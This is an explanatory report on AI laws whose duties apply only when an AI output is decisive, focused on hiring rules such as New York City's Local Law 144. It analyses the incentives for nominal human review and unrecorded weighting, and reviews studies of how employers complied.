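# Oversight rules that apply only when an AI output is decisive, and the incentives they create

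## What it means for a rule to depend on reliance

Laws on artificial intelligence in hiring, lending, medicine and public services often impose duties on an organisation only when an AI system's output is decisive, meaning that it replaces a human decision or strongly shapes it, even if a person formally signs the decision. These duties can include notifying the person affected, auditing the system, explaining the result and offering a chance to appeal. If staff treat the output as one consideration among several, the organisation may have none of these duties.

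Suppose two employers in New York City use the same product, which scores job applicants from 0 to 100, to choose whom to interview. The first employer gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the application 35 per cent and years of experience 25 per cent. The second swaps the weights of the score and the recruiter's reading. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rule that the city adopted in 2023 to implement it require the first employer to have an independent audit of the tool, no more than a year old, that compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The first employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The second employer has none of these duties, because the rule covers a score used alongside other criteria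 only if the score is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set". The rule also covers employers who rely on the score alone or use it to overrule other conclusions, but the second employer does neither.

Law firms read the rule the same way. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* observes that the definition appears to let employers use a tool without an audit when its output falls outside the listed circumstances. Proskauer had concluded from the proposed version that a tool is probably not covered if its output is neither the only factor nor the most significant one. On this reading, the rule treats applicants at the two companies differently because the employers' own accounts of how they decide differ by five percentage points, even though the applicants face the same software and nearly the same odds.

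### Reliance, stakes, technology and capability

A reliance trigger is a legal test that imposes a duty only if people rely on an AI output to a stated degree. It concerns conduct within the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, not the developer that builds or supplies the system.

Lawmakers can also attach duties to facts other than reliance. A stakes trigger depends on the decision itself. For example, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to "consequential decisions" about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A technology trigger depends on how the tool works. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, or on a proxy such as the computing power used to train it, regardless of who uses the model or why.

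Statutes often combine a reliance condition with other conditions. Local Law 144 applies only to tools that derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and the 2023 rule limits these to techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their relative importance. The law therefore does not cover a points table that a personnel manager drew up by hand. It also applies only to screening for jobs and promotions. Its reliance condition is that the tool must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

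Reliance is the hardest of these facts for an outsider to check. An applicant knows that she applied for a job. A vendor's documents usually show whether a product uses machine learning, and an independent laboratory can test what a model can do. But how far a recruiter relied on a score depends on the recruiter's reasoning and the employer's procedures, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence. In practice, regulated organisations therefore self-classify, deciding for themselves whether their systems fall under the rule. An employer can also easily change whether the rule applies by giving recruiters new instructions, without replacing the tool or stopping hiring.

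### A ladder of wordings

Legislators and regulators differ widely on how much a decision must rely on an AI output before a rule applies. The table lists their wordings from the narrowest, which covers the fewest uses, to the widest.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| "solely" automated | European Union, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with no human in the chain, on the common reading |
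| "substantially replace" | California, privacy regulations on automated decision-making | Decisions without a reviewer who understands the output, analyses it and can change the result |
| "weighted more than any other criterion" | City of New York, 2023 rule under Local Law 144 | Outputs that rank first among the criteria, stand alone or overrule the rest |
| "substantial factor" | Colorado, 2024 act, repealed before it took effect | Systems that make the decision or contribute substantially to it |
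| "materially influence" | Colorado General Assembly, Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Outputs that are more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome |
| "in whole or in part" | California, 2023 draft regulations, never adopted in that form | Any system that helps a human decide, even partly |

The order follows the ordinary meaning of the words, but a definition elsewhere in a law can move a phrase up or down. California's regulations are the clearest example. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), they define "substantially replace", which sounds much wider than "solely", as using an output to make a decision "without human involvement". The remaining difference between California and Europe is whose involvement counts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the vocabulary of human oversight, reports that Article 22 is widely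 read as requiring a human in the decision chain. California sets conditions on that human, so a clerk who clicks through a queue would not, on paper, take the decision outside the regulations.

New York City's test depends on how a score's weight ranks against the other criteria, not on how much the score influences the decision. An employer with two criteria can give the score up to 50 per cent of the weight and stay outside the test, while an employer with ten criteria can fall inside it by giving the score 11 per cent, if each of the other nine carries a little less than 10.

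Colorado's 2024 act covered any system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", as quoted in *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs* (Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi, 2025). *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 and that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay its start date. Under the new act, an output has material influence if it is a "non-de minimis" factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count. Both employers' use of the hiring score would probably meet this test, since a 35 per cent share of the decision is hardly trivial.

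According to the National Law Review, California's privacy regulator proposed a broad rule in 2023 covering any system that facilitates human decisions "in whole or in part", then narrowed it to systems whose output was a "key factor". The final wording, "substantially replace", is narrower still. Broad wording does appear in enacted law, such as the California Legislature's *Government Code section 11546.45.5*, which defines an automated decision system as one whose output serves "to assist or replace" human discretion, though the system must also materially affect people.

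### Why lawmakers choose reliance triggers

One practical reason for a reliance test is that a law covering all software with some role in a decision would reach most of the programs in an office. Legislators exclude some products by name. Local Law 144 leaves out junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets, and Colorado's list includes spell-checkers and web hosting. But the same ranking program can sort an address book or a shortlist, so whether a law should cover it depends on how it is used. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* collects public comments on a revised draft of the state's regulations, with the agency's replies. In it, businesses warned that even the draft's narrower definition might cover inventory systems and decades-old tools for tracking safety figures or bonus eligibility. New York City's department narrowed its definition between drafts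 "to ensure greater focus".

Business groups complain most about cost. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2025) urged the state's privacy agency to limit opt-out rights to significant decisions "made without human involvement". Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared Colorado's 2024 act would drive companies away from the state. The California agency said it chose its final definition partly because it would be simpler for businesses to implement.

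There is also an argument of principle that when a person weighs the evidence and decides, the law can already hold that person and the employer to account, and discrimination law applies whatever software they used. On this view, the new problem is the machine that decides alone. One commenter told the California Privacy Protection Agency that "automated decisionmaking" is a term of art from European privacy law and means a decision based solely on automated processing. The agency did not accept that its powers stop there, but it shared the underlying premise and repeatedly called the use of such technology without human involvement a "higher-risk use".

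Reserving the heavier duties for processes without a human makes sense if having a human in the process lowers the risk. Several commenters in California denied that it does. They pointed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, and argued that human oversight had not prevented patterns of bias in the past. In New York City, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* noted that employers typically do not use these tools for final hiring decisions, so a test of whether a tool's output outweighs every other criterion may miss the usual case. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) objected that the proposed rule was narrower than the statute it was supposed to interpret. The statute includes tools that "substantially assist" decisions, and a tool could seemingly do that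 without its output being the most important criterion.

### Exempting reviewed decisions and requiring review

A law can exempt an organisation from other duties when a human reviews an AI output, or it can make the review itself a duty. California's regulations take the first approach. The law firm Ogletree describes a "human involvement" exception, under which an organisation with sufficient human involvement avoids the compliance burden altogether. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, a survey of American legislation, found bills with an even lower bar, under which any human review of, for example, a healthcare document removes the duty to disclose that a business used AI. "In practice, even a cursory review can become an escape clause," Khan writes. Washington State instead requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny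 a healthcare benefit, and this review doesn't exempt the insurer from any other duty.

Under an exempting rule, an organisation can lawfully have no reviewer if it gives the notices and offers the opt-outs. It can avoid those duties by adding review, so it has reason to choose the cheapest review that qualifies. Under a rule that requires review, having no reviewer breaks the law. An organisation may still skimp, because doctors' time is expensive, but it gains nothing by understating the AI output's role. The exempting rule can also harm the person affected. If the review is only nominal, that person may get neither a real check nor the notice that would have told them to ask for one.

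Colorado's new act is mostly like the laws that require review. Having a reviewer does not exempt a system from the act if the output still has material influence. A consumer who receives an adverse result may ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

### What counts as review

Baum and Laux distinguish two causal roles a human can have in a decision process. A human is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override them. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective one to a switch. They illustrate the difference with two levels from an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at the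 next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Similarly, a recruiter who must confirm each rejection is constitutive, while one who may cancel rejections before the system sends them at midnight is corrective.

A person's causal position in a decision is a poor guide to how well they review it. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so a recruiter who confirms five hundred rejections in an hour without opening a file is still a necessary cause of every one. A supervisor with only a veto may catch more errors, given enough information and time. Baum and Laux add that two people in the same position can differ in whether they form a judgment independently of the system or through it. A reviewer who sees the score before the application may never form an independent view to compare with it.

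Review is nominal when the reviewer approves outputs without examining the case or has no real power to change the result. It is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. The Colorado General Assembly has put much of this second definition into law. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the result, consider the relevant primary evidence, and understand the output's limitations and principal factors. The reviewer also may not "default to the system output". The Colorado definition does not mention time. In California, commenters asked for an express requirement of sufficient resources and time, and the agency replied that a duty to analyse the output already includes both. That may be right, but a regulator can measure the time spent on a review more easily than it can judge the quality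 of the analysis.

### Two suspected responses

Critics of reliance triggers expect organisations to respond with nominal human review. Some commenters told the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies would escape coverage with "even glancing involvement" by a human, and alleged that employers had already used this strategy to avoid New York City's law. The agency answered that its definition sets a performance-based standard and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", because doing so while using a covered system would itself break the law. The agency is right about the law, but a business that misjudges its own coverage sends no notice to the people affected, so it is unclear how anyone would discover the violation.

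The other suspected response is undocumented weighting, the use of an AI output without a record of how much it counted in the decision. Where a duty depends on that weight, a written record of it is evidence that the duty applies. An employer who tells recruiters to "consider the score along with everything else" gives an investigator little evidence that the score outranked the other criteria, and may not know whether it did. Record-keeping rules do not necessarily help. Colorado's act requires a deployer to keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years, but it defines a deployer as a business that uses a covered system. Under that definition, a business that judges its tool to have no material influence need not keep a record of how it reached that conclusion.

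Both responses are predictions from the structure of the rules, and behaviour that looks like avoidance may have an innocent explanation. An employer may add a reviewer because it wants better hires, and its recruiters may never have thought in percentages. Distinguishing avoidance from ordinary practice requires evidence of what reviewers do with the outputs and what organisations write down. That evidence has to come from the fields where such rules operate, which are hiring, dismissal, credit, medical software and health insurance.

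## How the incentive works, with a worked example

An organisation that wants to keep its costs down can respond to a reliance trigger in three ways. It can accept that the rule applies and carry out the duties, such as audits and notices. It can pay people to review every case meaningfully, so that the AI output no longer settles the decision and the duties fall away. Or it can pay people to approve the outputs almost unread, claim the same exemption and risk a fine. Nominal review is the cheapest choice when

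*labour cost of nominal review + (chance of detection × fine)*

is less than both the cost of compliance and the cost of meaningful review.

Suppose the organisation makes 10,000 decisions a year and pays its reviewers $40 an hour. Nominal review, at 15 seconds a case, takes about 42 hours a year and costs $1,667. Meaningful review, at 15 minutes a case, takes 2,500 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a year, and costs $100,000. Compliance costs $60,000 and the fine is $500,000. These figures are illustrative, but the size of the fine is realistic. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to New York City's hiring law, puts the theoretical maximum penalty under that law at $547,500 a year.

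If there is no chance of detection, nominal review saves the organisation $58,333 compared with compliance, the next-cheapest option. Each percentage point of detection risk adds $5,000 to the expected cost of nominal review, so it remains the cheapest option until the chance of detection reaches $58,333 ÷ $500,000, or about 11.7 per cent. Above that point, the organisation complies rather than switching to meaningful review, which costs $40,000 more.

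The result depends on the caseload, because each additional case adds to the cost of review but may barely change the cost of an audit. The table keeps the other assumptions and holds the cost of compliance at $60,000.

| Decisions a year | Nominal review | Meaningful review | Break-even chance of detection | Cheapest option above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $167 | $10,000 | 2.0% | Meaningful review |
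| 5,000 | $833 | $50,000 | 9.8% | Meaningful review |
| 10,000 | $1,667 | $100,000 | 11.7% | Compliance |
| 50,000 | $8,333 | $500,000 | 10.3% | Compliance |

Meaningful review costs less than compliance only below 6,000 decisions a year. For a small employer, even a modest risk of detection makes meaningful review worthwhile. For an organisation with a large caseload, it is never the cheapest option on these assumptions, so a tougher regulator would get audits and notices from that organisation but not better review.

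The chance of detection depends on what an inspector can see. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard or override the output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a mathematical model of liability for human oversight, points out that this ability can't be seen in the output itself. An inspector can confirm that a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but a company with nominal review can often show the same paperwork. Logs of 15-second approvals would be better evidence of nominal review, if the company keeps them.

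### Stated and effective weight

An organisation can also claim exemption because the AI output counts for less than other factors. This claim can be sincere but misleading, because a factor's stated weight (the share the organisation says it has) can differ greatly from its effective weight (the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains).

A hypothetical employer combines three marks out of 100: an AI score with a stated weight of 0.30, and independent ratings by a recruiter and a manager, weighted 0.35 each. The AI score has the lowest weight, so it would fall outside New York's test, which is whether the score outweighs every other criterion. But the AI scores vary widely, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points. The recruiter and the manager give nearly everyone a mark close to 70, with a standard deviation of 5.

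When factors are independent, each adds its squared weight times its squared standard deviation to the variance of the total:

- AI score: 0.30² × 20² = 36
- Recruiter's rating: 0.35² × 5² ≈ 3.06
- Manager's rating: 0.35² × 5² ≈ 3.06

The variance of the total is about 42.1, and the score accounts for 36 of it, or about 85 per cent. Scoring one standard deviation above average adds 6 points to an applicant's total, while being one standard deviation above average on the recruiter's rating adds 1.75. To give all three factors the same influence, the employer would have to cut the score's stated weight to about 11 per cent.

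Statisticians know this problem from league tables. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the marks for publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications explain about 78 per cent of the variation in the dean's index. They also found that in six real indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings, the stated weights hardly ever matched the factors' actual importance.

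Correlation between factors can widen the gap. In the hiring example, a recruiter who sees the AI score before rating an applicant may give a rating closer to it. If both human ratings correlate at 0.5 with the score, and are related to each other only through it, the score alone can account for 93 per cent of the variation in the total. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a formula that corrects for such correlations, so that each factor contributes as much as its designer intended. To apply it, an employer would first need to keep the scores and ratings and examine how they relate.

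A regulator using stated weight and one using effective weight will reach opposite conclusions about this employer. Variance is also only one measure of influence, and it describes the whole applicant pool, not the few applicants near the interview cut-off.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

A firm can calculate an effective weight with a spreadsheet and a year of applicants' marks. Doing so is risky if the firm claims exemption because its score counts for little. A low figure would support the claim, but a figure of 85 per cent would be evidence against it that an investigator or opposing lawyer might obtain.

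Suppose, in the earlier cost comparison, that writing down the weights raises the chance of detection from 5 to 30 per cent. The expected fine then rises from $25,000 to $150,000, and nominal review goes from the cheapest option to the most expensive. The firm can avoid the extra $125,000 in expected fines by leaving the weights unwritten, without changing any of its decisions.

Researchers have described similar incentives in other settings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, using the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. Where liability requires recklessness or worse,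 model makers might avoid it "by not inquiring into what their model says or why", according to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). Social scientists call this deliberate ignorance. The cyber-insurance evidence concerns what companies do, while the other two examples mainly show a motive. None of the three is about employers who weigh hiring scores.

Ignorance protects a firm only where knowledge or records affect its liability. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on documenting algorithms, notes that a developer does most of the documenting and so chooses what outsiders can learn. It adds that claims of ignorance are a weak defence under strict liability, where a firm must pay for harm regardless of what it knew. A duty triggered by reliance on an AI output is vulnerable because the firm can decline to record that reliance.

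Higher fines may not solve this. A fine of $5 million would lower the break-even chance of detection from 11.7 to about 1.2 per cent if nothing else changed. But each extra percentage point of risk would then cost the firm $50,000 instead of $5,000, so it would have a stronger reason to keep no records. Scholars of corporate crime have made a similar argument. Hamdani and Klement show that harsh penalties on a whole firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explains that prosecutors often need evidence from the firm itself, and that holding it strictly liable for its employees' crimes "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate".

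### Duties that switch on all at once

Economists use "notch" to mean a threshold at which a cost or benefit changes abruptly. If the cost of a duty grew in proportion to a score's weight, an employer that cut the weight from 40 to 35 per cent would save an eighth of the cost. If the duty instead applied only above a notch between those two figures, the same cut would save the entire cost.

The best-known example is in France, where firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and meet several other obligations. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and a manager whose firm would otherwise have slightly more than 49 employees earns more by staying at 49. Only the most productive firms grow past 49 and bear the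 cost of the obligations, which the paper estimated to be equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, offer a different explanation. The spike at 49 appears in the headcounts that employers declare on their tax returns. It disappeared when the researchers recalculated the headcounts from payroll records, which employers cannot easily manipulate. The share of firms that under-reported their size rose from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. The share with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent once declared size passed 49, but hardly changed at 50 employees on the recalculated measure. It seems that many firms under-reported their size rather than staying small, and that the duties they took on depended on the size they declared. This partly undermines the estimates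 of economic cost, which assume that firms above the limit obey the rules.

The French case is the closest of these examples to self-classification under a reliance trigger. Askenazy and colleagues attribute the under-reporting to a legal headcount that is hard to calculate and not public, and to the low risk of a penalty for a false figure. The same conditions apply to the weight given to an AI score, and there is no equivalent of payroll data to check it against.

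Evidence from Colombia shows how such reporting can harm the public. Public bodies there may use simpler procedures for purchases below certain values, and they estimate each purchase's value themselves. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) found 49,631 more purchases just below the limit for small purchases than a smooth distribution would contain. The limit moves every January with the minimum wage, and the cluster moves with it, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the pattern. At the higher limit, above which an open tender is the default, purchases that buyers had kept under the limit attracted an average of 3.5 bidders, against 7 for those just above it. Later additions to the contracts took 46 per cent of these purchases over the limit.

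Thresholds can change what firms do as well as what they report. From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms with more than €50,500 in annual capital depreciation paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that line. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) estimates that the rule reduced the number of firms above the line by 18 per cent and lowered the employment, capital and value added of affected firms by about 10 per cent. *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production* (Gerster and Lamp, 2024) finds that German factories used more electricity when they qualified for an exemption from an electricity tax, and that the effect was larger when crossing an eligibility threshold brought a benefit on all their consumption. An employer might similarly give an accurate tool less weight than it deserves, or stop using it, to stay outside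 an oversight rule.

Gerster and Lamp's simulations show large distortions when much money is at stake and compliance is cheap. Nominal review is similar, since in the example $1,667 of labour avoids a $60,000 duty. But a notch does not always produce avoidance. *Adults in the room?* (2023), a study of small firms that may skip an audit if they stay under certain size limits, found no cluster of firms below the revenue limit. Revenue may be harder to adjust than an estimated purchase price, or the audit may have been worth having.

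### When meaningful review is worth its cost

The cost comparison so far leaves out the value of getting decisions right. Suppose the AI tool makes errors in 5 per cent of the 10,000 cases, meaningful review catches 60 per cent of them, and nominal review catches none. Meaningful review prevents 300 errors for an extra $98,333, or about $328 each. If the average error costs the organisation more than that, meaningful review is its cheapest option even with no chance of detection.

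Whether errors cost that much depends on who bears the loss. A lender that approves a bad loan can easily lose more than $328. An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant may lose almost nothing if the next applicant is nearly as good, even though the rejected applicant loses a job. Liability can shift some of that loss to the employer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models deployers that pay the full cost of checking AI work but receive only part of the benefit. When liability is weak or enforcement is lax, they put almost no effort into checking. Once they must pay for failures, deployers with cheaper and better human oversight gain a competitive advantage.

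*Null Compliance* notes that risk-averse firms sometimes follow a law of uncertain scope even when it does not apply to them, and that others comply to look better than their competitors. Bauer considers a firm that sells AI work backed by human experts and could prove their ability by promising to pay if the work fails. If clients could prove only half of the failures, the promised payment would have to be twice the loss to cover their losses on average, and courts may refuse to enforce a payment that far exceeds the loss. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, knows of no court that has accepted preserving human expertise as a reason to enforce such a payment.

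Even an organisation that wants meaningful review, and pays for fifteen minutes of it per case, may not get it, because reviewers decide how hard to look. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who compares the effort of checking with its expected gain. The gain is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that checking reveals the error, times the value to the worker of correcting it, minus the effort of redoing the task. A worker who bears little of the loss from a bad decision may rationally skip the check, even without automation bias. The model also predicts abrupt changes in behaviour, so a small difference in skill at spotting errors can separate a worker who checks from one who approves everything.

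A reliance trigger can also lead an organisation to give decisions back to people, which may be what legislators want. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that 20 of the 41 policies it examined restrict "solely" automated decisions. Twelve explicitly give people a right to human intervention after such a decision. An employer that relies less on a score and lets recruiters judge the applications escapes the duties, but it also removes the reason for them.

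Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, argues that a firm's incentive to cut production to escape regulation can be too weak as well as too strong. The exempt firm may cause more harm per unit, but it also makes fewer units. This argument applies to AI only if the organisation actually relies less on the output, rather than describing its reliance differently.

It also matters whether the people who take over decide well. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of UK law, examines systems that withhold uncertain predictions and leave those cases to people. It finds that it is often unwarranted to assume that unaided human judgment is better in such cases. An employer that abandons an audited tool for recruiters' own judgment may therefore make worse decisions, and as *Null Compliance* points out, no law requires it to disclose bias among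 its human reviewers.

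## Hiring: New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers, journalists and state auditors have since looked at how employers responded to the reliance trigger in Local Law 144 and how well the city enforced the law.

### The audit and its costs

The audit consists mostly of calculating an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The auditor takes the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides it by the share for the most successful group. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the rule that implements it. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a résumé-screening tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent) and 170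 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), so Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The employer must post the ratios on the jobs section of its website and keep them there for six months after it last uses the tool.

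The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool that gives one group a ratio of 0.6. But federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the figures the employer has published. *Null Compliance* suggests that some lawyers may therefore advise clients to ignore the city's law, because a city fine is a smaller risk than a federal case. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the law does not define whether a violation means a tool, a job posting or an applicant. Admitting that the law applies can cost an employer far more than the auditor's fee, which gives employers a stronger reason to conclude that they are exempt.

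The notice to applicants must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one. An applicant who distrusts the tool may have no option except to apply elsewhere.

### How the definition took shape

Under the 2023 rule, a tool meets the "substantially assist or replace" standard if the employer relies solely on its "simplified output" (such as a score, tag or ranking), gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. A tool can meet this standard at any stage of hiring. In DCWP's résumé example, the employer needs an audit even though it uses the tool only for early screening and people make the final choice.

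DCWP published drafts in September and December 2022 and the final rule in April 2023. It says the December draft narrowed the definition of a covered tool, while the final rule expanded the list of techniques that count as machine learning or artificial intelligence. Mike Fetzer's public comment on the December draft refers to a third part of the technical definition that dealt with cross-validation, a way of testing a model on data held back from its training. The final definition has only two parts, so it apparently covers models that the draft would have left out. The reliance tests did not widen in the same way, so an employer whose software met the technical definition could still avoid the law by giving the output less weight.

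*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 comments that DCWP received in January 2023. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, seven from developers of hiring systems, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from employment platforms. Few came from labour unions. Platforms and developers generally found the law too broad and burdensome, and developers asked for narrower definitions, exceptions and more control over the audits. One platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" criterion because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. DCWP could interpret the phrase but could hardly have deleted it, because it comes from the statute.

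Some objections were practical. In a comment posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, about 29 for each, and said it could not process them effectively without data analytics. It asked for an exemption for health care, arguing that the ten-day notice period would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter, identified only as Tim, argued that the usual alternative is worse because a recruiter scans a CV for ten seconds, decides on instinct and records no reason, so nobody can audit the decision.

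People who knew the drafting process told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Interviewees also said that the last-minute addition of the phrase "substantially assist" sharply reduced the number of companies covered. The documents only partly support that timeline. The phrase was in the law the city council passed in 2021, and the Center for Democracy & Technology was already objecting to the greatest-weight test in 2022. The April rule made that test final, and employers could then plan around it.

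### The null compliance study

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. They searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not submit applications. The researchers drew the sample at random from a list of 511 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top internship providers, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

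The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 employers with an audit report (5 per cent) and 13 with a notice (3 per cent). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had both.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot see how they weigh a tool's output. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases in which an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but cannot tell whether the law applies. Researchers cannot calculate a violation rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

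The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice. The table shows the legal position under the city's rule for each.

| Possible reason | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no covered tool | No duty |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Violation |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Lawful if the decision is right, a violation if it is wrong |
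| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Violation if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and withholds the results | Violation |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Lawful, but it must still post the audit results online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably a violation, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

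Only the third reason matches what critics of reliance triggers predict, and it covers honest judgments as well as convenient ones. The first reason covers both employers that never bought such a tool and employers that stopped using one because of the law. Some legislators would count it as a success when employers stop for that reason. One employer told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

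The researchers also sent the employers 387 messages and received 26 completed surveys. Twenty-three of those employers said the law did not apply to them. They could have meant that they had no tool or that they considered their tool unimportant, and the few employers who replied may differ from the rest. The websites offer better evidence that some employers had considered how much they relied on their tools. One posted an audit report but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That statement is not enough for an exemption, because a score can outweigh every other criterion without being the only one.

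The consumer organisation Consumer Reports, which helped with the study, warns in its summary, *New Research*, that if a hiring manager pays most attention to an AI result that the company describes as one of several equal factors, "it's not clear how that would come to light".

### The later count of audits

The study's search was early, and some employers may still have been waiting for an auditor. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for audits published from July 2023 to November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. Some of the organisations were software vendors, which have no duty to publish. The researchers found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies used applicant tracking software. The gap suggests possible violations but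 does not measure them, because such software can store and sort applications without producing a score that meets the city's tests. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

The two studies differ on whether employers hide bad results. In *Null Compliance*, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the students began their search. This suggests that employers hide bad results. Gerchick and colleagues, however, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. The first figure counts ratios and the later one counts audits, each of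 which contains many ratios, but the later figure still shows that many employers and vendors publish unfavourable numbers.

An applicant may still learn little from a published audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data outnumbered those included. Employers without enough real data may use test data, and some reports relied on scores from a random number generator. Employers may also pool data with other users of the same tool, so a reader often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

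### How employers placed themselves outside the law

The clearest evidence that employers used the reliance tests to avoid audits comes from auditors and lawyers who worked for them. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, Cybersecurity Law Report, September 2023) reported conversations with several. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, said that several clients had put audits aside once the final rule appeared, explaining that "they had enough substantial human involvement". James Sherer of the law firm BakerHostetler had heard organisations argue that their tool was "not sufficiently determinative". Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law thought that many companies were reasonably taking this position, since their tools helped them handle large numbers of applications without outweighing other factors.

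In these accounts, employers compared the new wording with their existing hiring process. No one mentions adding reviewers or changing weights. If these accounts are typical, the rule's main effect on such employers was that they cancelled a planned audit, and it did not lead them to add even nominal review.

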